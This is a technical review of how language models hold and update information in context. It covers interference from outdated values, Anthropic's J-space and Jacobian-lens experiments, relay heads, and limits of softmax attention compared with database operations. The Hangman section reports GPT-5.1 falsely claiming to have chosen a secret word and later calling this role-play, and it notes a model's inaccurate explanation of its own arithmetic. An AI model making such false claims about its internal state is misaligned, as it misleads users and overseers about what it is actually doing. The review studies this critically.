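Wang and Sun measured how well 30 models resisted interference, using the area under each model's accuracy curve as its score. A model's size predicted its score, but the length of its context window did not. Size and window length together explained 26% of the variation in scores. Among models with windows of about 128,000 tokens, the link between size and score was much stronger.

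Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used a similar test on 39 models but also asked for the first value in each category. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy fell from 94% to 25% for the first value and from 94% to 3% for the latest. All 39 models did better overall on first values, whereas in comparable experiments new information usually interferes with people's memory of old information. The size of the gap varied widely between models. Out of a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 for first values and 170 for latest ones, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186 and 22.

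In their data, size predicted how well a model kept the first value but not how well it found the latest, which seems to contradict Wang and Sun. However, this data uses estimated sizes for commercial models, and lists GPT-5-nano with the same 2.5 trillion parameters as GPT-5. Wang and Sun compared only open models, so their result on size is more reliable.

### Telling a model to forget

People can deliberately discard information when told it is out of date. Wang and Sun tried to get models to do the same by adding an instruction to forget all earlier updates to a category. With 100 updates, this raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. Many of the remaining errors were values from just before the instruction, as if it had drawn attention to them. Models could also generate a correct statement that the answer would be near the end of the text, but this did not make them any better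 at finding it. Writing out a chain of thought helped in only one of four pairs of models.

Wang and Sun got much better results with a fake conversation. They inserted a question about the current values, an invented reply and a new request before the last 120 updates, so that the earlier updates seemed to belong to a finished task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45. All entries were still in the cache, so the model must have used them differently when processing later tokens. This is some evidence that models can ignore part of their context when the text contains the right cue, although accuracy still fell as updates accumulated.

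Wang and Sun contrast the steady decline in models with a plateau in people, whose recall stops getting worse after a certain number of old items. They took the plateau from earlier research and did not test people themselves. *The Influence of Active Removal from Working Memory on Serial Dependence* describes experiments in which people memorise a set of letters and then judge whether another letter was in it. They are slower and less accurate at rejecting a letter from the previous set, so they either don't routinely remove old items or don't remove them effectively. But people can also keep old knowledge from interfering. In an experiment from *Working Memory and Attention*, they first learned colours for 120 objects and then had to remember new colours for some of them, and the old colours did not interfere.

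### How an old value wins

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked about one variable at a time, which avoids the problem of long replies. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable had a single value, but it got worse as the number of old values grew, even though the texts stayed the same length. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. GPT-4o also made errors when there were 64 old values, but none on texts of the same length without updates.

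They explain this with a simplified one-layer transformer that copies a value with a probability equal to its attention weight:

$$\frac{P(\text{current value})}{P(\text{any old value})}=\frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_c$ is the match score of the current value, and $s_1$ to $s_k$ are the scores of the $k$ old ones. If the current value scores 3 points higher than each old value, it gets about 20 times the weight of any one of them. Its share of the attention on all these values is then 80% with 5 old values, 50% with 20 and 17% with 100. The old values together can therefore get more attention than the current one, even though each gets much less.

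Real models behave partly like this. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old preference from a dialogue, the share of its attention on old values was 19 percentage points higher than when it answered correctly, after adjusting for length. In Pythia-160M, removing attention heads that promoted old values corrected 38% of such errors, while removing random heads in the same layers corrected 9%. Information about the current value was still available in Qwen's final layer when the model answered with an old one. A probe on that layer gave the current value an average probability of 85%, although this doesn't show that the model used the information.

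Guo and colleagues also raised the match scores of the current value and lowered those of old values in selected heads, which increased Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 42% to 89%. The software making the adjustment already knew the current value, so the experiment shows what causes the errors rather than how to avoid them in ordinary use.

Interference can apparently arise either when an attention head selects an entry or when later layers use what the head retrieves. This would reconcile these results with Gong's, in which attention had usually found the right letter. An old value appears next to the same variable name as the current one, so a head that searches by content will match both, just as Gong's heads matched lures.

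It is less clear which old values interfere most. Guo and colleagues mostly saw recent values intrude, whereas Chattaraj and Raj found that early ones intruded when there were few updates. Repetition also matters. When a dialogue mentioned an old preference again shortly before the question, Qwen gave an old value in 76% to 95% of cases, partly because the wording could suggest that the person had changed their mind back. Adding a note that the preference was no longer current reduced the rate to 26%.

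### Long texts

Earlier research on long contexts mainly tested whether a model could find a single fact. Chattaraj and Raj recount that models recalled facts less well from the middle of a long text and gave too much weight to its first tokens. One reason for the weaker recall may be the blurred positional information that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in the middle of long lists. Wu and colleagues identified long-range copying heads, which copy facts from distant parts of a text into the answer. Finding the current version of a fact is a partly different task. Guo and colleagues ranked the heads in Qwen by how well they copied a value that appeared once, and then by how much they attended to the latest of several values. The two rankings overlapped only in part.

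More recent models can handle simple updates. With 256 old values and brief reasoning, GPT-4o gave an old value for 32 of 36 prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Recent models still make errors when no line in the text gives the answer directly. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items such as parcels between 16 slots, and asked what a certain slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's failures were replies that reached the length limit. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when the prompt listed the final contents. The task is closer to following swapped cups than to remembering a value, because the models had to work out a state from thousands of dependent steps. Their errors therefore don't show that they recalled an old entry instead of a newer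 one.

Writing out intermediate steps can help with such tasks. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) compares models with and without a chain of thought as they count certain records in a long text. Those without one attend to all the records at once when they answer, and their counts are unreliable. Models with a chain of thought list the records one by one and develop a clearer internal representation of how far they have got, which may help them avoid skipping a record or counting it twice.

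A chain of thought still can't improve the entries that the model has already stored for the text. *Trace as State* (2026) has the model read the text again with its earlier reasoning placed in front, so the keys and values of the text can reflect that reasoning. Across DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max, this usually gave better results than placing the same reasoning after the text.

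### Designs that keep less

Many models and applications don't keep the whole cache, which changes both what a model can look up and what can interfere:

| Design | What stays available | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Keys and values of the most recent tokens | Direct access to anything older |
| Sparse attention | Often the whole cache, but each query reads only part of it | Whatever the selection misses at that step |
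| Recurrent layer | A state of fixed size that every token changes | Exact separate entries |
| Summary | A shorter text in place of the original | The wording, and any detail the summary omits |

If every layer of Llama-3.1 70B used a sliding window of 4,096 tokens, its cache would stop growing at 1.25 GiB. Information from tokens outside the window could still have an effect, because tokens inside it may have picked that information up while the older tokens were within reach. Over 80 layers, information could in principle travel more than 300,000 tokens this way. But the model could no longer retrieve a detail from an old token if no later token had picked it up.

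A recurrent layer mixes everything into one state. In a simple version, the state is a matrix $S$, and each token adds the product of its value $v$ and key $k$. Suppose the key for "visual art" has length 1 and comes first with "Braque" and then with "Pollock". Looking up that key returns the sum of both values, so the old one interferes directly. Some recurrent layers use the delta rule instead:

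$$S_{\text{new}} = S + (v - Sk)\,k^{\top}$$

The term $Sk$ is the value that the state currently returns for this key. The rule subtracts it and adds the new value, so a lookup now returns only "Pollock". *Removing information from working memory with a delay* describes a similar process in a model of human memory, where people remove an item by unlinking it from its context. People may weaken the wrong memory if they recall the outdated item inaccurately, just as the delta rule disturbs other values if their keys are similar to the one it updates.

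Recurrence alone doesn't prevent interference. When Gong trained one kind of recurrent model on the n-back task, its performance also declined as $N$ increased. *LiveMem* (2026) combines both kinds of memory by adding a recurrent branch to a model with ordinary attention, so a compressed state retains information from deleted keys and values. Removing parts of the system confirmed that the deleted text still influenced predictions through this state.

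Summaries can remove old values from the text. The perfect scores on the final contents of the slots show how much this can help, but whoever writes the summary must first work out the current state, which the models failed to do. Adding a correct reminder just before the question leaves the old values in place and is less reliable. It raised accuracy from 41% to 99% in Qwen2.5-14B but only from 42% to 65% in Llama-3.1-8B. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026) describes StateLM, a model that manages its own context with tools. The model has to learn to use them for part of the central executive's job, deciding what to keep.

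### Which human features carry over

The context window can hold new links between arbitrary items, which Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer consider the main function of working memory. Interference also has similar effects in people and models, as both accept lures and confuse outdated items with current ones. The typical direction may differ, since old values seem to interfere with models' recall of new ones more often than the reverse.

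The context window doesn't share human working memory's limit of about four chunks or its need to keep items active. But this difference matters less than the size of the cache suggests. Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer report that performance on tasks that require people to relate several items correlates closely with standard measures of working memory, even when all the items stay in view. So people can reach a limit even when they have nothing to remember, and a model is in much the same position whenever the whole text fits in its window.

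A transformer can match the results of updating in human working memory, but it doesn't remove the old item. A person who replaces orange juice with apple juice on a mental shopping list can drop the orange juice, whereas a standard transformer keeps both and has to favour the apple juice each time it uses the list. Similarly, when a model manipulates an item, it has to store the changed version at a new position alongside the original. The cache alone is therefore more like a written record than a working memory. The comparison with working memory fits better if it includes the attention heads and later layers that select from this record, since most of the human-like errors arise there.

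## What a model keeps active without writing it down

The cache keeps earlier text available, but a model uses only part of it at any moment. The model may also need an intermediate result that does not appear in the text, as in two-step inference. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", it probably needs "spider" to be active in the residual stream, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word.

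Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such active content in Anthropic's Claude models. They compare the cache to what some psychologists call activity-silent working memory. On this account, people can hold an item in memory through temporary changes in the connections between neurons, without continuous activity, and reactivate it when cued. The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of the brain in which many separate processes read from one small shared store.

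### Reading a vector with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens translates an internal vector into a list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to write, either next or later. A small change to the residual stream at one layer and position passes through the remaining layers, reaches later positions through attention, and alters the final vectors there. For very small changes, the effect is proportional to the change, and the lens uses the matrix that relates the two, called the Jacobian.

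In any single text, this matrix also reflects what that text happens to require. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over positions and over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final vector at the same or a later position $t'$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nudge in a certain direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.3 in a text about insects, 0.2 in a fairy tale and 0.1 in a news report. The average is 0.2, so the direction favours "spider" in general. A direction that raised the logit by 0.6 in one text and lowered it by 0.3 in each of the other two would have an average effect of zero.

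To read a vector, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The function $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the vector, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and so assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. The method works fairly well in late layers and less well in earlier ones.

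The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so adding enough of these vectors together could produce almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to vectors that can be made by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space lies within the residual stream, which also contains a great deal of information outside the J-space.

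In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens returns mostly noise, and in the last few it shows the token the model is about to write. The results below come mainly from the layers in between, about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A tool built from effects on words also finds the steps of a silent calculation, which is less expected than finding content that a model can put into words. Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, suggests a reason in one of the three invited reviews that Anthropic published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Many parts of a network may produce a concept such as "basketball" and many others may use it, so sharing one direction for it at each layer is efficient. In some texts one of those uses is to write the word, so the average effect on words points towards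 the shared direction. Nanda expects the match to be rough, because many concepts have no single token.

### Holding one thing while writing another

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". Across a range of layers the top word was "orange", and words such as "fruit" and "imagery" also appeared. In the last layers the readout changed to "edly", the next token. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared first and "seven" appeared in later layers.

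Over many such trials, the concept almost never appeared without an instruction. It appeared in a substantial share of trials when the model was told to think about it, and still appeared in some, though fewer, when the model was told to ignore it. The instruction may matter less than these results suggest, since merely mentioning the concept could activate it almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it.

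These readouts show what is active but not whether the model uses it. To test that, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged two concepts in the residual stream:

$$c=V^{+}h, \qquad h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

The two columns of $V$ are the J-lens vectors for, say, "spider" and "ant". The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ measures how much of each is in $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If $h$ contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", then $h'$ contains 0.5 and 3, and everything else in the vector stays the same. After the swap, the model completed the sentence about the animal that spins webs with "6", the number of legs on an ant.

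On 50 factual prompts with one unwritten intermediate step, swapping the intermediate concept made the expected new answer the most likely one in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. This swap took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had the answer. That makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the vector for "ant" contains some of the answer "6".

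Gurnee and colleagues also built a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging the residual stream over prompts that implied the concept. Only 10% to 15% of the variance of these vectors lay in the J-space. Swapping just this part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the larger remainder did so in 28%. When they held the concept's J-space component at its original value, swapping the remainder worked in 6% of prompts, so most of the remainder's effect came from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

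The same intervention can change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It failed mostly where the original concept had been weak in the J-space, especially for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or its directions for them don't line up with the number tokens.

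Nanda and two colleagues repeated some of the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with mixed results. Swapping a concept had a weak effect on what the model reported. In factual questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, and the tests with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks the questions may have been too easy, the model too weak or his team's set-up faulty. He still finds the original evidence for active intermediate results compelling, but for now the strongest causal tests are those Anthropic ran on its own Claude models.

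### Available information that stays out of the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages broken into lines of similar length. Continuing such a passage requires tracking how many characters a line contains, and the model broke its own lines at about the right place. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line instead, numbers appeared at 20 positions in one passage, and the model answered "46". They then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties. The answer changed to "65", but the same replacement did not change where the model broke its lines.

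The model therefore represented the line length in both cases, but the length appeared in the J-space only when the model had to report it or use it in a further step. A concept can also be present in the J-space without affecting the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the passage's language, and changed "Hola" to "Bonjour" when it had to give the word for "hello". But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

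Line length is temporary information that the model uses, so by a broad definition it is in working memory even when the lens doesn't show it. This complicates any comparison between the J-space and working memory as a whole. The J-space seems to contain what the model has made available for tasks beyond the most routine. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks will need it, and they don't know what causes a concept to enter it.

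### What a model can do without it

In a broader test, the researchers found the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position and removed the residual stream's component along each of them. They increased the ablation from light to medium to heavy by widening the band of layers. They left out the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to disrupt its internal steps without preventing it from producing output.

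Even heavy ablation hardly affected the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a review was positive, decide whether a sentence was grammatical, or find an answer in a passage. But accuracy on the questions with an unwritten intermediate step fell to nearly zero. Summaries, translations, analogies, sonnets and the decoding of simple ciphers became clearly worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. The ablation didn't simply break the network, since it changed the model's predictions much less on ordinary text than on the multi-step questions.

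With its J-space ablated, the model also did badly on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions for which it had to produce the answers itself. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, nevertheless describes the loss as one of "higher-order" thinking and lists the recall of simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space. In the tasks it still did well, the model could choose from given options, apply a label or copy words from the passage. Some of the difference between the tasks may therefore lie in whether they require content that the prompt doesn't provide, rather than in the number of steps.

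### Why written steps withstand the ablation

The ablated model did much better on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps replace results the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

When Opus 4.5 answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 directly, the lens at the last position showed 21, then 42 and finally 49, in successively later layers. If an ablation removes 21 before the model has doubled it, the calculation fails. A model that writes "4 + 17 = 21" can read the 21 from the text later, and finding something in a text is one of the abilities the ablation leaves intact.

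Writing also gets around a restriction on attention. A later position can look up what the model computed at an earlier position, but only from layers below the one that does the lookup. If the model finds 21 two thirds of the way through its layers, the early layers at later positions can't use it. Once 21 is a token in the text, it enters at the first layer and the whole network can work on it. (What a transformer can compute with and without written steps is also a matter of mathematical proof, which belongs to the comparison with production systems.)

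The design of the ablation probably exaggerates the advantage of written steps. When the model is about to write 21, that number is among its most likely next tokens, so the ablation leaves its J-lens vector in place. In a direct answer, 21 is an intermediate step that the model doesn't write, and the ablation can remove it. The comparison is still good evidence that direct answers depend more on unwritten content, but the size of the difference doesn't measure how much memory the written steps save.

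### How much is active at once

Gurnee and colleagues report several figures for the capacity of the J-space, and they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 vectors | How many J-lens vectors improve a reconstruction of the residual stream more than random directions do, in the median case | Several vectors may represent one idea |
| At most 10% of variance | How much of the variation in the residual stream these vectors explain, beyond what random directions explain | A small share can have a large effect |
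| About six words | How many unrelated words from a list are among the top 25 lens words in at least one middle layer | The words may be active in different layers |
| One or two words | The same count at a single layer | Concepts without a token of their own don't count |

The last two figures come from lists of 80 words that the model read in sequence. With unrelated words, the number present in the lens stayed at about six however long the list became, and all but the most recent few dropped out. With words from one category, such as animals, almost all 80 appeared after the model had read only the first few. After the word "shark", the lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". So a long list of animals in the lens means that the idea of animals is active, not that the model is holding 80 separate items.

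A change of category quickly cleared the old words from the lens. When colours followed eight animals, colour words dominated after a single colour. While the category stayed the same, words remained in the lens long after the model had read them. New content seems to displace old content in the lens, which does not happen in the cache.

None of these figures measures how many words the model could remember, because it only had to read the lists, and every word remained in the cache, where attention could still access it. The six words are closer to what someone has in mind partway through a list than to a score on a memory test.

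Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, at first thought a capacity of 25 looked high compared with most estimates for people, which are three or four items. They suspected that many of the 25 vectors were different aspects of one thing, and the list experiments, which Gurnee and colleagues added later, support this. The model also had difficulty solving a multi-step arithmetic problem silently while keeping another concept active, which fits a limited capacity, although Dehaene and Naccache describe the decline in performance as moderate.

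A count of active vectors could also be too low. In their review, Butlin and colleagues point out that the lens detects only concepts that have a token, so the count may miss much of what is there. They also doubt that the evidence yet shows a single store. The representations the lens finds may have little in common beyond influencing future words. For example, some may be used for arithmetic and others for creative writing. In that case, there would be no single capacity to measure.

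The lens also represents the J-space as a loose collection of concepts. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not how the model binds them together, so we can't tell from a count of words how much structure a model keeps active.

### Carrying a concept to later positions

In the brain, loops between regions can keep an item active over time. Transformers lack such loops, which Dehaene and Naccache call a key difference. Processing at each position ends with the last layer, so to keep a concept active at the next position, the model has to retrieve it from the cache or work it out again.

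Gurnee and colleagues looked for attention heads that do the retrieving. Using only each head's parameters, they measured how strongly its value and output matrices pass on J-lens vectors compared with random directions. They also checked whether the output for each vector resembles that vector more than it resembles other J-lens vectors. They selected the 1% of heads in the middle layers that did best on both measures. These relay heads, which the paper calls broadcast heads, are mostly in the first half of the middle layers.

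When Gurnee and colleagues set the output of the relay heads to zero, 67% of the top 25 lens words stayed in the top 25 at the worst-affected layers. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers kept 86% of them there. Removing the relay heads changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. The relay heads therefore matter more for what the model keeps active than for what it writes next in ordinary text.

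A test with implanted concepts shows that later positions depend on these heads. The researchers told the model that someone might have put a thought into its activity and asked it to report what it noticed. Throughout the user's message, they added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" to the residual stream. The model named the word at the relevant point in its reply. The word had not appeared anywhere earlier in the text, so the information must have come from the vectors at earlier positions. Removing the relay heads lowered the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09. Removing random heads did not lower it.

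This is the most direct evidence that a model can use unwritten content from one position at another. It is less clear how well the heads do this in normal use, because the researchers supplied the concept and controlled its strength. Butlin and colleagues also note that the scores used to select the heads are averages, so a head could score well by relaying only part of the J-space or by relaying all of it imperfectly.

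Dehaene and Naccache suggested a test with a delay, similar to experiments in which animals have to link two events separated by a gap. Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors, devised a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river". Preliminary results indicate that ablating the J-space makes it harder for Claude to complete the sequence when other words come between the two, but not when they are adjacent. The first word is still in the cache in both cases, so the difficulty would be in bringing it back into use.

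### Secret words and other unwritten choices

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.1, hosting a game, claimed to be thinking of a five-letter word and told the player that it contained no A. When the player asked it to be honest, it replied that it had not stored a word anywhere and that its claim had been role-play. This is surprising if Claude can keep an orange in mind while copying a sentence, because hosting Hangman also requires keeping something in mind without writing it down.

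A model's reply about whether it has chosen a word is weak evidence of what happened inside it. Dehaene and Naccache note that Lindsey and colleagues found a mismatch between how a language model adds and its explanation of how it adds, so the reply about the word could also be wrong.

*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that doesn't rely on such statements. The model has to choose an object silently, confirm that it has done so, and answer a series of questions comparing it with other objects. If the model has fixed on an object, such as a tiger, the hundredth question is no harder than the first. Otherwise, it has to keep each answer consistent with all its earlier ones, which becomes harder with every question. The paper predicts that a model without a fixed object will eventually contradict itself, for example by agreeing that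 the object is heavier than an elephant and later that it is lighter than a cat.

A contradiction of this kind would be evidence that the model hadn't settled on one object, although it could also have chosen one and made a mistake about its weight. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that it had, because the model can check each new answer against the earlier ones in its context. A stricter test would be to have the model choose from a small set, such as the numbers from 1 to 10, and then ask about each option in a separate copy of the conversation. A model that had settled on 7 should say yes only in the copy where it is asked about 7.

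The experiments on Claude don't conflict with such failures, because none of them requires the model to hold on to a choice it hasn't written down. The instruction to think about citrus fruits stays in the context, so the model can return to it at every token it copies. It can also work out 3² − 2 again whenever necessary. In another test, which looks closer to Hangman, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. At the last position before the name, the lens showed "Soccer", and replacing it with "Rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby". But the model might not have chosen a sport until that position.

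The test with "lightning" shows that unwritten content can survive until a later position, but it doesn't involve an arbitrary choice. A Hangman host has to pick one word from thousands for no particular reason, then check guesses against that same word for several rounds. The model can write "I'm thinking of a word" just as well without choosing one, so training may do little to make it choose at that point. Even if the model does choose a word, early layers can't read it in later rounds if it becomes active only in late layers.

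Researchers could test this directly by applying the lens where the model claims to have chosen a word, then checking whether the same word reappears with each guess. If it does, replacing it at the first position alone should change the model's later answers about letters. If the model can't reliably hold a choice internally, the host needs a place to write the word where the player can't see it. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* argues for such a private working memory. The secret word is then an ordinary token in the model's context, and every layer can attend to it in every round.

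## How far attention resembles a database

The words query, key and value suggest a comparison with data storage. In a key-value store, such as the dictionary type in many programming languages, each key leads to one value, so looking up "Bob" might return "Rome". *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) describes attention as a differentiable version of this lookup, which returns a mixture of all the values instead of just one. "Differentiable" means that a small change in the query changes the result slightly. Training needs this property to adjust the parameters step by step, and an exact lookup lacks it because a key either matches or doesn't.

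### What a relational database guarantees

A full database offers much more than lookups by key. *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (Codd, 1970) proposed the relational model, which treats stored data as tables whose rows are all different and have no meaningful order. Suppose one table records that Alice lives in Paris and Bob in Rome, and another that Paris is in France and Rome in Italy.

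| Operation | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Find the row for Bob | Bob, Rome |
| Projection | Keep only the city column | Paris; Rome |
| Join | Match the two tables on the city | Alice, Paris, France; Bob, Rome, Italy |
| Aggregate | Count the people | 2 |
| Update | Change Bob's city to Oslo | Bob, Oslo |
| Deletion | Remove Alice | Only Bob's row remains |

Codd called selection "restriction" and left arithmetic to the surrounding programming language, but later query languages can also count and add. The results depend only on what the tables contain. Searching a million rows may take longer than searching ten, but the answer is just as exact.

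Projection is the database operation with the closest counterpart in attention. A head's value matrix keeps some of the information at a position and drops the rest, much as a projection keeps some columns. But the matrix stays the same after training, whereas a database user can choose different columns for each query.

### Selection weakens as the text grows

A head can't select one token and exclude the others, because softmax gives every token some weight. If one token scores $s$ points higher than all the others, and the others score equally, its weight in a text of $n$ tokens is

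$$w=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n-1}$$

For a lead of 10 points, the weight falls as follows:

| Tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the match | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The match is as good as before, but the small weights of the other tokens add up. To keep a weight of 0.96 at a million tokens, the lead would have to rise to about 16.9.

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that such dilution must eventually affect every head that attends to the whole text. A model with a finite vocabulary starts from a finite set of vectors. Its layers are continuous functions or weighted averages, so the later vectors stay within a bounded region however long the text is. The match scores are dot products of these vectors, so they are bounded too. If the highest and lowest scores differ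 by at most $\delta$, no token in a text of $n$ tokens can have a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows.

The proof doesn't give the length at which this becomes a problem, since that length depends on $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of scores in Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, the spread ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across heads and averaged 5.69. In that file, a head with the average spread could give any one token at most 7% of its attention. The head with the largest spread could give one token over 99%, or 72% in a text of a million tokens if the spread stayed the same. One head in Gemma 7B had a spread of 32.74, enough to focus on a single token at any practical length. These percentages are upper limits that assume every other token has the lowest score, but the closest competitor usually scores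 well above that.

Training can therefore make particular heads sharp enough, but Veličković and colleagues showed that this requires large parameters, which they expect to encourage overfitting and make the wrong token more likely to get the highest score. *SSA* (2025) describes the opposite of dilution, in which softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token when its inputs are very large, whether or not that token is relevant.

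Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% for 16 items, 89.7% for 128, 53.8% for 1,024 and 12.4% for 16,384. The spread of attention over more items is probably not the only cause of this decline. The items came from the same distribution at every size, so the largest item in a bigger set was closer in value to its competitors and easier to confuse with them. The researchers also tried making the attention weights more unequal by lowering the softmax temperature when attention was spread out, but this raised accuracy at 1,024 items only from 53.8% to 57.7%. The same adjustment helped more in a whole model, Gemma 2B, which did better on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks when fine-tuned with it.

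Another remedy is to multiply the scores by $\ln n$, so that they grow with the text. A lead of $s$ then becomes $s\ln n$, and the weight of the match becomes

$$\frac{n^{s}}{n^{s}+n-1}$$

With a lead of 2 before the multiplication, this is 0.999 at 1,000 tokens and even closer to 1 at a million. The method works for any lead above 1, but it also sharpens heads that should be averaging. Sigmoid attention weights each token independently, so adding tokens doesn't reduce the weight on the others, but Veličković and colleagues note that this makes it harder to rank tokens against each other.

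The limit applies to each head, so having many heads doesn't remove it. However, later layers read the blended vector rather than the weights, so a weight of 0.02 can be enough if the other values are small or cancel each other out.

### Averages, counts and totals

Softmax is better suited to averages than to selection. If all tokens have the same score, the head returns the mean of their values, however long the text is. But the mean doesn't contain a count. If such a head gives "red" a value of 1 and every other word a value of 0, it outputs 0.3 for three reds among ten words and also for thirty among a hundred. To recover the count, the model has to combine this output with the length of the text, or compare the tokens with one whose score is fixed, as in the counting rules that Friedman and colleagues found.

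*Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) builds this property into its theory by treating the context as a probability distribution over tokens, which records each token's share of the text but not the total number of tokens.

### Updates, deletion and a head built as a dictionary

Adding a token to the cache resembles inserting a row in a database. Standard attention has no operation for changing or deleting a row, so old values remain and can interfere with new ones. Brösamle built attention heads that do allow updates. Their queries and keys are strings of 64 numbers, each +1 or −1. A head returns the value of the most recent earlier token whose key exactly matches the query, or zeros if no key matches. The software can therefore store the cache as an ordinary dictionary, in which a new entry overwrites any earlier one with the same key.

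Other tokens can't dilute the result in such a head, and the time per lookup doesn't grow with the length of the text. The model still has to learn to give Bob's old and new cities the same key, or the old city will remain stored.

Brösamle trained language models of this kind with up to 834 million parameters. At the larger sizes, they predicted text only as well as softmax models with slightly more than half as many parameters. They were also clearly worse at recalling rare phrases and at finding one fact in a long, repetitive text. This could mean that blending is useful in itself, for example because a word with a similar meaning can also match. But exact lookups are difficult to train. Brösamle had to start with a soft approximation and gradually harden it, and describes the method as a first attempt, so better training may narrow the gap.

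### Joining two facts

Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of many people, such as "the mother of John is Helen", then the professions of those mothers, such as "Helen is a doctor", and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. A database would join the two tables on the mother's name. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single attention layer can't do this reliably if

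$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ is the length of each head's output, $p$ is the number of bits per number, and $n$ is the number of people, of mothers and of possible professions.

Their proof involves three imaginary people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has to answer the question. All three know that it is about John. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier one message but can't talk to each other.

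1. Grace can simply tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know this, so her message has to work for whichever mother Grace names.
2. There are $n^n$ possible lists of professions, and Faye needs $n\log_2 n$ bits to tell Xavier which one she has. If she sends fewer, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't know which is right for a mother on whom they differ.
3. An attention layer works under the same restriction. At the position of "John", each head's output is a fraction:

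$$y=\frac{F+G+X}{F'+G'+X'}$$

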